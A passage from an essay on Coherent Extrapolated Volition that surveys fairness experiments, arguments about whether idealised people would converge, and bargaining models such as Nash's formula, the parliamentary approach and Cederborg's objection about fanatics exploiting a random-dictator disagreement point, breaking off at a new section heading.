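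*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, found more variation. Participants made a real decision about whether to redistribute money between two other people (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay*). The source of the inequality affected their decisions much more than the cost of redistributing did.

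People disagreed mainly about luck. Those with a *meritocratic* view accept inequality that comes from better performance but not from luck. *Libertarians* accept both, and *egalitarians* accept neither. The meritocratic view was the most common in Western countries, but the other two had substantial support in many places. Norway and China were at opposite ends of the range. In a separate comparison, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accept significantly more inequality than Norwegians, even in identical situations.

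All the formulas above use only the final amounts, and no such rule can reproduce a meritocrat's judgments. Suppose one worker has 10 dollars and another has nothing. A meritocrat would redistribute the money if the first worker won it in a draw, but not if they earned it. The sum, the product and the lower of the two amounts are the same in both cases. An AI that derived its rule from what people think now would probably need to know how each person got what they have. It would also have to deal with people's disagreement about luck.

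### From people's judgments to a rule

Across the experiments, people often reject the largest total when it leaves someone with very little. The results are much less consistent on how much of the total people would give up to avoid this, partly because the answer depends on how the researcher asks. Gates and colleagues point out that asking what is "fair" can lead people to think about equality and need, while asking which society they would like to live in can lead them to weigh equality against the benefit to the group. Neither question is neutral, and someone has to decide which answer the AI should use.

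The answers are also quick. Participants in the health department study spent an average of about six minutes on the survey, whereas Yudkowsky wants to know what people would think after decades of growing up. Intuitions about distribution may be rules of thumb that usually work but go wrong in unfamiliar cases. Discounting ratings of well-being twice, if people really do this, would be an example.

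The experiments also don't solve the problem of scale. The researchers gave everyone's benefits in the same units, such as dollars, seconds or points of enjoyment, so they learned how people combine interests that are already comparable, not how people would compare Ruth's gain with Tom's.

Even with perfect data on people's preferences, someone would still have to decide how to choose a rule. Suppose 70% of people prefer the results of the product rule and 30% prefer those of the sum rule. An AI could use the product for everything, use each rule for a share of decisions, or look for a compromise, such as a high average with a minimum for each person. Using the product because more people prefer it would apply majority rule to the choice between formulas, and someone would have to decide to use majority rule.

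The best reply is that extrapolation has to start from the judgments people make now. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) argue that we should test a theory of just distribution against observed moral judgments. If the two conflict, we revise the theory's principles and test them again, though we may eventually keep the theory and reject some of the judgments. Extrapolation would treat each person's own views similarly. The AI might show someone that they had discounted well-being twice, or that they chose differently when a principle had a name, and work out which answer they would keep.

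Researchers can already do a little of this by asking the same people a question in several ways, showing them where their answers conflict and letting them revise those answers. Whether more reflection would lead different people to agree more is a separate question. The reply is a good reason to collect such data for a derived rule, which could later overturn the first answers. It is a much weaker reason to program the product rule into an AI today, because that would be a fixed rule even if a survey had helped to choose it.

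## Whether extrapolated people would agree

Experiments record what people think now, but a derived rule depends on what they would think after learning far more and reflecting for years. They would also have to agree enough to produce a rule at all. They could agree on facts, such as how hot Bangkok gets in April, or on values, such as whether rest matters more than adventure. They could also agree on a procedure for choosing a city while still wanting to go to different ones.

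### Agreeing on facts, values and procedures

Extrapolation should increase agreement most on questions of fact. In his post about neuroscience, lukeprog expected extrapolated people's beliefs to converge even if their preferences didn't, because of a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, reason perfectly, and each know the other's current estimate (and know that the other knows, and so on), their estimates must be equal.

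People who start with different probabilities can still end up nearly agreeing if the evidence is strong. Suppose Ruth is 50% confident that a hotel is clean and Sam is 10% confident. They then read reviews that would be a thousand times more likely if the hotel were clean than if it were not. Ruth's confidence rises to 99.9% and Sam's to 99.1%.

Agreeing on facts can also expose a disagreement about values. Two neighbours may both oppose a car park, one because it might flood the street and the other because they dislike cars. If they learn that it wouldn't cause a flood, only the second will still oppose it.

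A group can agree on a procedure even when its members' values still conflict. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom think for a year and keep their original rankings. Suppose also that each of them values staying at home at 0.2 on their own scale from 0 to 1.

| | Ruth | Sam | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Staying at home | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
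| Drawing lots between the cities | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each city is worse than home for one of the friends, so they can't unanimously agree on any city. But all three would rather choose a city by lot than stay at home.

This agreement is fragile, because the friends could also scale their utilities and add them, which would send them to Bangkok. Ruth and Sam would do better under that formula than by drawing lots, and Tom would do worse. If they all know this beforehand, they may argue about procedures just as they argued about cities. Arbital concedes that people agree on a method more easily when the AI hasn't yet produced an answer. But extrapolated people would know everything the AI knows, including which procedure favours them. They would agree only if they cared about fairness for its own sake or had no better way to get what they want.

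### The case for convergence

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to settle disputes caused by factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people wish were weaker. He also argued that kind wishes add up while hostile ones tend to cancel out. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so they wished for the same things. Suppose ten people on each side want their own side safe and the other side harmed. The wishes about each side cancel out, so two more people who want everyone safe create a majority for keeping both sides safe. But the hostile wishes cancel only if the sides are about equally strong. If one side has fifteen people and the other has ten, fifteen people want the smaller side harmed and only twelve want it safe, including the two who want everyone safe.

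The argument also relies on the emotions that nearly all humans share. Yudkowsky thought a wish to be a better person seemed universal across cultures, though he called his intuitive evidence for this worthless. He doubted that there was one grand moral theory that everyone would find. But he thought people were more likely to agree when the need was obvious, so they might support emergency help for humanity without agreeing on much else.

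### Porter's doubt about human nature

Mitchell Porter, commenting on lukeprog's post, thought it naive to expect that the way humans make decisions, even after idealisation, would contain an impersonal formula for combining everyone's wishes. He suggested that human morality is roughly self-interest plus sympathy plus *plasticity*, by which he meant that culture can shape a person's morality. The stronger influence can be plasticity, as when someone says they would accept torture to spare a vast number of people a speck of dust in the eye, or self-interest, as when an idealist burns out.

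On this account, egalitarian values come from politics. People with different aims need a way to settle whose wishes take priority, and equality is what they can all accept. But someone who thinks about values as an individual will easily find reasons to drop any that bring no personal benefit. Porter found it very plausible that an individual amplified to superhuman proportions would put self-preservation first and look after other people mainly for its own enjoyment. Any altruism would mostly concern situations that didn't affect it. If so, an AI that produced democratic results would do so because of the culture it started from or its designers' morality.

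Porter offered no experiments, and the evidence about present-day people is mixed. The British veil-of-ignorance studies suggest that some people would stick with a fair choice even when it leaves them worse off. But people in different countries judge inequality differently, which supports his claim that culture matters.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people would, on reflection, drop a value because it came from their culture. Their selfish impulses also have causes outside their control, and many people would rather lose some of those impulses than their sense of fairness. Whether they would actually lose the impulses instead depends on how the AI treats a wish to be less selfish.

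Porter's account also allows for agreement on a procedure. If self-interested people adopted equality because they had to live together, their amplified successors might do so again for the same reason. They would need roughly similar power, since someone who could ignore the others would not have to compromise.

Great wealth might also make selfishness matter less, because people usually run out of ways to spend money on themselves before they run out of ways to help others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, takes this argument seriously but notes that some selfish wishes have no natural limit. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. That is weak evidence about extrapolated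 people, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

### Why present agreement may not last

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that present moral agreement is a good guide to what people would conclude after reflection. People with very different values all want health and wealth, partly because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both support hospitals. With advanced technology, the first might want to create a state of undifferentiated bliss that contains hardly any preferences, and the second might see little value in it.

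Social pressure can make people's values look more alike, and eventually become more alike, without any reflection. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought also considers the spread of liberal values, which may reflect moral insight, or may reflect who won the Cold War or which values suit an industrial economy. The last two causes might not affect extrapolated people.

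People also haven't reflected for very long. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who are close together because they set off from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by five degrees are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. If they were all walking down into the same valley, their paths would converge.

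Forethought accepts that people would be more likely to reach the same beliefs if there were a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks. But that truth might be so far from what people now want that they would refuse to act on it, or would avoid learning it. If there is no such truth, people have only their starting points and methods of reflection to guide them, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that shared human preferences are too weak to make them agree. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

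Having similar values doesn't always make the remaining differences easier to live with. In another of their examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie may find it easier to make a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both gods.

These are strong arguments against the hope that everyone would choose the same ideal future. The essay assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so small disagreements can lose much of it. CEV can do something useful with much less agreement, since people who disagree about the best possible experience could still all want to prevent a plague. But a rule for dividing all the world's resources would need more agreement than that, and the essay gives good reasons to doubt that extrapolation would produce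 it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in partial agreement combined with trade between people whose values differ. MacAskill now estimates that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is between 5% and 10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1%. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), a reader argued more pessimistically that if people heavily modify themselves and their descendants, and evolutionary pressures select their beliefs, future humans will be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse answered that the essays had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill did not consider them very unlikely.

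### Whether even one person has a single answer

Extrapolation could also give several answers for the same person. Suppose Ruth believes that killing an animal just for a nicer meal is wrong if the animal can suffer, that chickens can't suffer, and that eating them is fine. Once the AI corrects her belief about chickens, she can make her beliefs consistent either by giving up chicken or by deciding that killing animals for a nicer meal is acceptable even if they can suffer.

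Either choice may lead her to revise other beliefs. If she gives up chicken because suffering matters so much, she may conclude that people should also stop foxes from killing chickens. If she keeps eating chicken, she may lose her objection to eating dogs. Her choice could depend on whether she visits a farm or a good restaurant first. After enough revisions, the two possible versions of Ruth could disagree more than Ruth and Sam do now.

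Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, raised this objection to CEV in 2010. According to the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, he argued that an inconsistent person could have many different extrapolations, and that choosing between them or combining them would be very difficult. In his experiments with a program that reasons with probabilities, repairing the program's inconsistent beliefs step by step could leave it with very different beliefs. He wanted people to resolve their own inconsistencies, and proposed combining their present goals and beliefs rather than extrapolated ones. Because he tested a program, his experiments show that such drift is possible but not how far a person's beliefs would drift.

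A defender of CEV could reply that extrapolated people would know about these effects. Ruth could notice that her conclusion depended on visiting the farm first, and keep thinking until the order no longer mattered. This would remove some accidental differences, but there might still be two stable views she could reach, each of which would survive everything she learned later. Yudkowsky was willing to accept more than one self-consistent result for humanity as a whole, provided it led to a good place to live.

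### Objections to ideal advisers

Philosophers had already found similar problems in theories of what is good for a person. In one group of theories, which Rosati (1995) called "Ideal Advisor" accounts, a person's good is whatever a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to pursue. These theories use what the informed version would want for the actual person, rather than for itself, because the two need different things. For example, someone going to the cinema needs to look up when the film starts, but their fully informed version already knows.

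Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach was unworkable. He made four main objections:

- *Too many voices*: a person's outlook changes over time, so the ideal versions of Ruth at 30 and at 60 may give different advice.
- *Remembering is not living*: some lives can be judged only from the inside, and living one can spoil a person's judgment of the next. The adviser might therefore live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a monk's life with a gambler's memories mixed in may be quite unlike having been a monk.
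- *Madness*: the process could drive the adviser insane.
- *Better off dead*: an adviser used to near-perfection might see an ordinary life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and recommend death.

These objections reflect a worry about idealisation itself. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations idealisation removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A being who has lived every possible life may no longer care about things the way Ruth does.

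In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that CEV has to meet a lower standard than these theories. It only has to estimate what people value well enough to produce a decent outcome, whereas a theory that defines what is good for a person must be right in every case. They suggest simulating many versions of Ruth, starting from different times and following different paths, and appointing some of them to a parliament whose members vote and trade. This avoids the second and third objections because no member has to live several lives or lose its memory.

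The parliament deals with the first objection only if its members' views can be combined well. One commenter asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when people don't accept it as a final solution between people. If a third of Ruth's versions had her present ranking of the cities, a third had Sam's and a third had Tom's, their votes would produce the same cycle as before. Muehlhauser and Williamson also acknowledge that no member has the experience to compare its life with all the others, and that if most of Ruth's possible lives drove her mad, a random selection could let mad versions of her decide the vote. They leave the fourth objection largely unanswered.

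In the comments, Yudkowsky responded to the fourth objection by suggesting that the adviser's dismay comes from the human tendency to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. The extrapolation would have to remove this bias anyway because it makes people's choices inconsistent. The adviser could then judge Ruth's life by what it contains instead of by how far it falls short of the adviser's own. Another commenter added that an adviser who pitied Ruth should recommend raising her to its level, not killing her.

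He also doubted that living a life always gives someone the best view of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, but he wouldn't want the AI to treat that as a reason to give him some. The argument is persuasive about heroin, but it requires somebody to decide which experiences inform people and which corrupt them.

Forethought lists further choices of this kind, such as how much weight to give first intuitions compared with simple principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far a person is willing to move from their original views. Joe Carlsmith, whose work on idealised values the essay cites, argues that nothing settles these choices. People could learn more facts and still not know how to weigh their intuitions. Their present views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Their idealised views can't settle the matter, because even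 a brainwashed person may approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that people must decide for themselves which of their possible selves to trust.

An AI extrapolating billions of people would have to make that decision for them. It could still learn from versions of Ruth that disagree with each other. If nearly all of them, however they reflected, would hate to see her tortured, the AI has good reason to prevent it, even if they can't agree on whether she should eat chicken.

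### What CEV does when wishes conflict

Under CEV, the AI should leave a matter alone where people's extrapolated wishes conflict. Yudkowsky insisted that the AI must never force an answer, and he accepted that there might be nothing that humanity wants. He would let the programmers try a few plausible definitions of "want", perhaps by varying how far the AI extrapolates and trying two different orders for its calculations. If those attempts failed, the AI should stop.

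Searching through more definitions would be risky, because a programmer who tries enough of them will eventually find one that makes people appear to agree. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen attempts, the last would probably succeed only because its remaining flaws were hidden.

Leaving things alone works well for pizza toppings, since each person can eat what they like, but it is harder to defend when doing nothing also harms someone. Suppose extrapolated humanity is evenly and passionately divided over whether parents may refuse a blood transfusion for their young child on religious grounds. A child will die tonight without a transfusion, and the parents refuse. If the AI leaves the matter alone, the child dies, and the half of humanity that sides with the parents gets the outcome it wanted.

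Yudkowsky's early principle that it should be easier to stop something than to bring it about doesn't help much, because one side wants to stop a death and the other wants to stop the AI from overruling a family. The AI would need a further rule for deciding which of these counts as interference.

Arbital discusses a simpler conflict, in which two people want juice and you can bring only one kind. It recommends looking for a juice they both like and, if there isn't one, doing something like tossing a coin. A superintelligence might be able to do the first by inventing a blood substitute that the parents would accept. But some people object to the interference itself. For example, one group may want to end wild animals' suffering while another wants nature left alone, and no new technology for controlling nature would satisfy both.

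A coin toss would give the child an even chance, but half of humanity would object if the AI then acted on the result. It would be better if both halves accepted some procedure, such as a court ruling, despite disagreeing about the transfusion. If they accepted no procedure, the AI would leave the matter alone by default. That default is itself a fixed rule, and it favours whoever is content with what happens when the AI does nothing.

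## Bargaining among people who still disagree

People whose wishes conflict can sometimes make a deal. Suppose Ruth and Tom have ten days of holiday to spend together. Each day in Cardiff is worth 1 to Ruth and 0 to Tom, and each day in Amsterdam is worth 1 to Tom and 0 to Ruth. If they can't agree, they will stay at home, which is worth 0 to each. Both would rather divide the days between the two cities than stay at home, but they still have to agree on how many days to spend in each. Bargaining theory studies which agreement people in this position will or should reach.

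### What each side gets without a deal

The *disagreement point* is what each party to a negotiation gets if there is no deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain that it affects the outcome because nobody will accept a deal that is worse for them than no deal, and because someone who gains little from agreeing is in a stronger position to hold out for more.

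Nash's formula, which multiplies people's gains, measures each gain from the disagreement point. If Ruth gets $d_R$ without a deal and Tom gets $d_T$, the formula selects the number of days in Cardiff, *x*, that maximises

$$(x - d_R)(10 - x - d_T).$$

The answer is 5 days, plus half the difference between $d_R$ and $d_T$.

| Without a deal | Ruth gets | Tom gets | Days in Cardiff | Days in Amsterdam |
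|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at home | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ruth visits an aunt in Cardiff for four days | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Tom has to work, which he hates | 0 | −4 | 7 | 3 |

As with the neighbours' plot, the units don't matter, so nobody has to compare Ruth's gains with Tom's. But the result depends on what would happen without a deal. In the last row, Tom loses two days in Amsterdam only because his alternative to a deal is worse, even though he likes both cities as much as before.

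Ruth either has an aunt in Cardiff or doesn't, but an AI that combined billions of people's wishes would only be imagining a negotiation, so somebody would have to specify what happens when it fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty with a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as the bargainers and consider several disagreement points:

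- *Anti-utopia*: each party gets the worst result that any available option would give it.
- *Random dictator*: a lottery picks one party, whose favourite option then goes ahead. A party's chance of winning is proportional to its weight.
- *Doing nothing*: the agent takes no action.

They don't find any of these uniquely compelling, and the choice among them can change the result. In one of their examples, Abdullah has a grant to award and is torn between a utilitarian view that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. Suppose he finds the two views equally likely.

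| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease in one area | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, the anti-utopia point would be 10 for the first view and 0 for the second. Disease eradication would win with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, against 0 for both cash and leaflets. Adding the experiment lowers the first view's worst result to −50, and cash wins by 60 × 10 = 600 to 65 × 9 = 585. Neither view favours the experiment, but including it weakens the bargaining position of the view that most objects to it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring any option that another option beats on one view without being worse on the other.

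### The parliamentary model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a less formal kind of bargaining in 2006 and published a sketch of it in 2009. As Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe it, a person who is unsure about morality imagines a parliament. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. In the version they favour, the parliament works as follows:

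1. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one issue for votes on another, suggest new options, or agree to support a compromise.
2. Each delegate votes for one option, in the belief that a lottery will decide the result and that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning.
3. The option with the most votes wins, and no lottery takes place.

The imaginary lottery stops a majority from ignoring everyone else. If the delegates knew that the largest group would win, those representing a theory with 51% of the seats would have no reason to compromise. When they expect a lottery, even a few votes give an option they hate some chance of winning, so they have a reason to bargain those votes away. Counting the votes in the ordinary way at the end avoids the risk that the lottery selects something almost nobody wants. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but because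 the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they don't.

Newberry and Ord apply the model to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 consider only human welfare and favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 also count pigs but not clams, so they favour the linguine. Ten count all animals and favour the curry, and the remaining 20 object only to pork. Most delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine, but nobody strongly opposes the curry. They think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, although few delegates rank it first.

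Delegates can also show which issues matter most to them. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal confidence in two theories that disagree on both questions. One gives most weight to the donation and the other to the killing. If Jenny treats the questions separately, the Nash formula gives a coin toss for each, which scores 0 on average under both theories, on scales from −10 to 10. If she settles them together, she can follow each theory on the question to which it gives more weight, which scores 9 under both.

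Greaves and Cotton-Barratt criticize bargaining because its answer depends on which decisions Jenny groups together. They also point out that the Nash formula can give the same score to dividing a charity budget equally between two causes and to tossing a coin for the whole amount. They tentatively conclude that adding up the theories' values on a suitable scale is better.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge a related weakness. If a parliament takes one decision at a time, its decisions can form a cycle, as the three friends' votes on pairs of cities did. A single vote on everything would prevent this but would be far too complicated for a person to work out. That might be less of an obstacle for a superintelligence.

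### From moral theories to people

Arbital adapted the parliament to CEV by having delegates represent extrapolated people instead of moral theories. A parliament doesn't need the common scale that Yudkowsky's 2004 account left unexplained. As in his imagined auction, each person has the same limited influence and decides how much of it to use on each issue. A small group could therefore defeat a much larger one on a question the larger group hardly cares about.

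Yudkowsky's example is the protection of animals. He doubts that most people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence was available, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. The objectors would have to give up some influence over other matters, which he thinks is fair. Other people might not accept that the programmers should build in the protection without that concession.

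Bargaining among people differs from bargaining among moral theories because people can want one another to suffer. A moral theory that forbids pork, for example, does not require the delegates of other theories to suffer. Among people, the bargaining that helps a minority protect animals could also help a minority that wants to hurt people.

### Cederborg's objection

Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, assumes that the extrapolation works and that every delegate represents its person perfectly. In the paper's scenario, a few fanatics consider everyone else a heretic and sincerely believe that heretics deserve the worst punishment an AI could devise. Their delegates will vote for this punishment unless the others offer them something better. Since all the delegates expect a lottery to decide the outcome, the others will make large concessions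 to remove those votes.

Yudkowsky gives numbers in a note on the Arbital article. Suppose that 1% of people would, as dictator, impose −100 on everyone else, while the other 99% would give everyone else +1. Without a deal, a member of the majority can expect

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = 0.99 - 1.00 = -0.01.$$

The fanatics could therefore demand the whole future in return for doing no harm, and the majority would accept, because getting nothing (0) is better than −0.01. Pretending to be a fanatic wouldn't help anyone, since the calculation uses what each person would really do as dictator.

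If the fanatics didn't care about resources, the deal would have to include some punishment. Suppose they would impose a punishment of −10,000 instead of −100. The majority could then expect about −99 from the lottery, so it would accept a punishment of −98 to avoid it. Cederborg argues that the agreed punishment could be almost arbitrarily terrible, as long as the AI could think of something much worse.

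The fanatics' small numbers don't protect the majority much. If the worst punishment were a million times as bad as an ordinary good outcome is good, about 8,000 fanatics in a world of eight billion would make the majority's expected value negative. But the argument holds only if an AI can make people's lives much worse than it can make them good. If the fanatics could impose only −1, the majority's expected value would still be 0.98, and they would have little reason to give anything up. The argument also requires some people to remain cruel after extrapolation. Many who want heretics punished might change their minds if they knew more, but a designer can't count on all of them doing so.

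In the same 2023 note, Yudkowsky conceded that the objection was more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He added that anyone who would not reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He did not settle which disagreement point should replace the random dictator.

Telling the delegates that there is no lottery would keep a group with 1% of the votes from threatening anyone. But as Cederborg points out, any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. Both the fanatics and the small group that wants to protect animals would lose their influence.

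### Other disagreement points

Another disagreement point could take away the fanatics' advantage while keeping the incentive to compromise. To compare the possibilities, suppose that the two groups are dividing the world's resources, and that each group's utility equals its share. The parliamentary model doesn't specify how delegates divide the gains from a deal, so let us use the weighted Nash formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use for theories of unequal probability. It selects the division that maximises

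$$(m - d_m)^{0.99}\,(f - d_f)^{0.01},$$

where *m* and *f* are the shares of the majority and the fanatics, and $d_m$ and $d_f$ are what each would get without a deal. For a random dictator, $d_f$ is the share of the world that the fanatics would accept in exchange for their 1% chance to punish everyone.

| Without a deal | $d_m$ | $d_f$ | Fanatics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1% |
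| Random dictator, if the fanatics' chance is worth half the world to them | −0.01 | 0.5 | 50.5% |
| Random dictator, if it is worth the whole world to them | −0.01 | 1 | 100% |
| Anti-utopia | −100 | 0 | 100% |

With a random dictator, the fanatics get more the more they value cruelty. The anti-utopia point is worse, because the fanatics get everything even if they care only moderately about punishment. Measured from −100, the majority's gain is 100 from a deal that gives them nothing and 101 from a deal that gives them the whole world, so the difference has little effect on the formula's result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition under which a view with 1% of the weight can win in this way. Their remedy for the rat experiment wouldn't help here. It removes an option when another is better on one view and no worse on the other, but the fanatics prefer the punishment to everything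 else, so it would remain.

If the AI does nothing when bargaining fails, the fanatics get only the share that their numbers would suggest, and cruelty no longer gains them anything. But people who are comfortable now can hold out for more. Someone dying of a disease that the AI could cure would accept almost any deal, whereas a healthy billionaire could wait. The designer would also have to say what "nothing" means, because if this AI did nothing, another group might build one, and the majority's prospects would then depend on who that group was.

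Giving each person an equal share of the world's resources wouldn't remove the threat, although it sounds fairer. Yudkowsky's note assumes that the same resources can do 100 times as much harm as good. If the fanatics spent their 1% on harm and everyone else spent their 99% on good, the majority would again end up with 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01. Equal shares would protect people only if nobody could use their share to hurt others, and the designer would have to define what counts as hurting. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop an approach related to equal shares for a single person, based on the intuition that each option should receive resources in proportion to the person's confidence in the theories that recommend it. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

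The Arbital commenter who doubted that equal votes would prevent a fight over the AI suggests giving each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of a disagreement point, which is what would actually happen without a deal. But it would give the most influence to whoever could do best in a fight, which conflicts with equal treatment, one of Yudkowsky's aims.

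### Ignoring hostile wishes about other people

Cederborg proposes changing the rule so that the AI considers a wish about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he approves of the AI considering it. The same rule would protect everyone whose wishes the AI combines. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition, so their delegates could no longer use it in negotiations, and the majority would have no reason to make concessions to them. A wish to protect animals would still count, because it isn't about Steve.

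The rule answers the objection directly, but it excludes some wishes that many people consider reasonable. Someone might want a murderer to go to prison because he deserves it. That wish is about the murderer, who is unlikely to approve, and it doesn't express concern for his well-being. The AI could still imprison him to protect other people, but not because he deserves it. A wish to take money from someone who won it by luck might not count either, although many people think such redistribution is fair.

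Much also depends on what "about Steve" and "well-being" mean. A fanatic might ask for a world without heresy and claim that this wish was about the world rather than about Steve. Another might sincerely believe that suffering would save Steve's soul, which is a form of concern for his well-being. Cederborg thinks almost any common-sense interpretation would block the threat in the original example, and that seems right. Disputes about children are harder. In the blood transfusion case, both the parents and their opponents may be acting out of concern for the child. The rule would then allow both wishes, and the AI would still have to choose between them.

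There is a further gap in whom the rule protects. Cederborg's most extreme example has the AI create enormous numbers of new minds, designed so that Steve cares about them, and torture them to hurt him. The AI could reject that plan as a hostile wish about Steve. But if someone wanted to create and torture minds for pleasure, with no thought of Steve, the rule as Cederborg states it would not exclude the wish, since the new minds are not among the people whose wishes the AI combines. A designer could extend the protection to them, but would first have to decide which minds deserve it. (Majorities that are indifferent to such minds are a separate problem.)

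Cederborg concludes more broadly that Steve has a strong reason to oppose any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV. Billions of other people would decide which wishes about Steve the AI adopts, and Steve would have no meaningful say. Cederborg accepts that someone who enjoyed other people's suffering would see nothing wrong with this arrangement, and says that an AI that gave Steve a real say would no longer be doing what a group wants.

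The last step is debatable, because a country whose constitution protects individuals can still govern itself, and extrapolated people might choose similar protections. But if they voted on Cederborg's rule in a parliament with an imaginary lottery, the rule would not yet be in force, so the fanatics could threaten everyone during that vote and demand compensation for giving up the threat. To prevent this, the programmers would have to adopt the rule before the first vote, along with their own definitions of well-being and of a wish about someone else.

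## Whether the choice of rule can be handed to the process

Cederborg's rule would protect people only if the programmers adopted it before the first vote. Seth Baum argued in 2020 that many decisions have to be made before any process for combining people's views can begin. Someone has to decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them (aggregation). The process can reconsider these decisions later, but how it does so will depend on the initial choices.

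### Decisions that come before the process

Baum's example is women's suffrage. In the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of men oppose the change while 80% of women support it, then 60% of all adults support it, but an all-male electorate will reject it. The women can't correct this by voting, because the mistake is in who can vote. Baum says that designers likewise cannot "let the AI figure it out", because their decisions concern how the AI would figure anything out.

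How preferences are measured can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, whose estimates of the yearly discount rate run from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit a hundred years from now counts almost 500 times as much as the same benefit today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of the variation reflects what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how the researchers measured the rate. If an AI learned from people how much to value the future, the result would therefore depend partly on the method its designers chose.

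Extrapolation adds more choices of this kind. Yudkowsky wants the AI to model people growing up together because he expects this to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. He also doubts that more reflection always helps. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned that having children is wrong because coming into existence can harm a person but cannot benefit them. If everyone acted on this, humanity would die out. Baum accepts that nobody knows whether such cases are common, but the designer must still decide how much reflection to allow.

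How much this weakens the case for letting a process decide depends on why designers want one. Those who hope to avoid thinking about ethics will not succeed. Those who believe that crowds decide better than individuals need a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the crowd, or their reasoning is circular. The reason that still holds is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Even then, Baum argues, a process can at most reduce how much designers impose their own views. Baum and Slavkovik agree, and consider the choice of aggregation rule the most important of the three decisions.

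### A start that can improve itself

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can start from nothing. He replies that the programmers should try to get the initial dynamic exactly right but don't have to succeed. He compares the initial dynamic to an AI just clever enough to improve its own code, whose first version can be clumsy as long as it can find a better one. The programmers could adjust the initial dynamic for years, and it could make obvious repairs to itself before working out what should replace it.

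The history of suffrage gives this reply some support. All-male electorates eventually admitted women, so a bad start was not permanent. But women marched, petitioned and argued with the men who had votes. People whom an AI leaves out of its model would have no such influence on the result, unless the people in the model already cared about them.

Different starting points might settle at different end points, each the best by its own standard. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting points and where they lead, and predict what wise and humane philosophers would think of them. If one clearly stood out, the AI could choose it. If several were acceptable, he would be content with any of them.

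### Voting on how to vote

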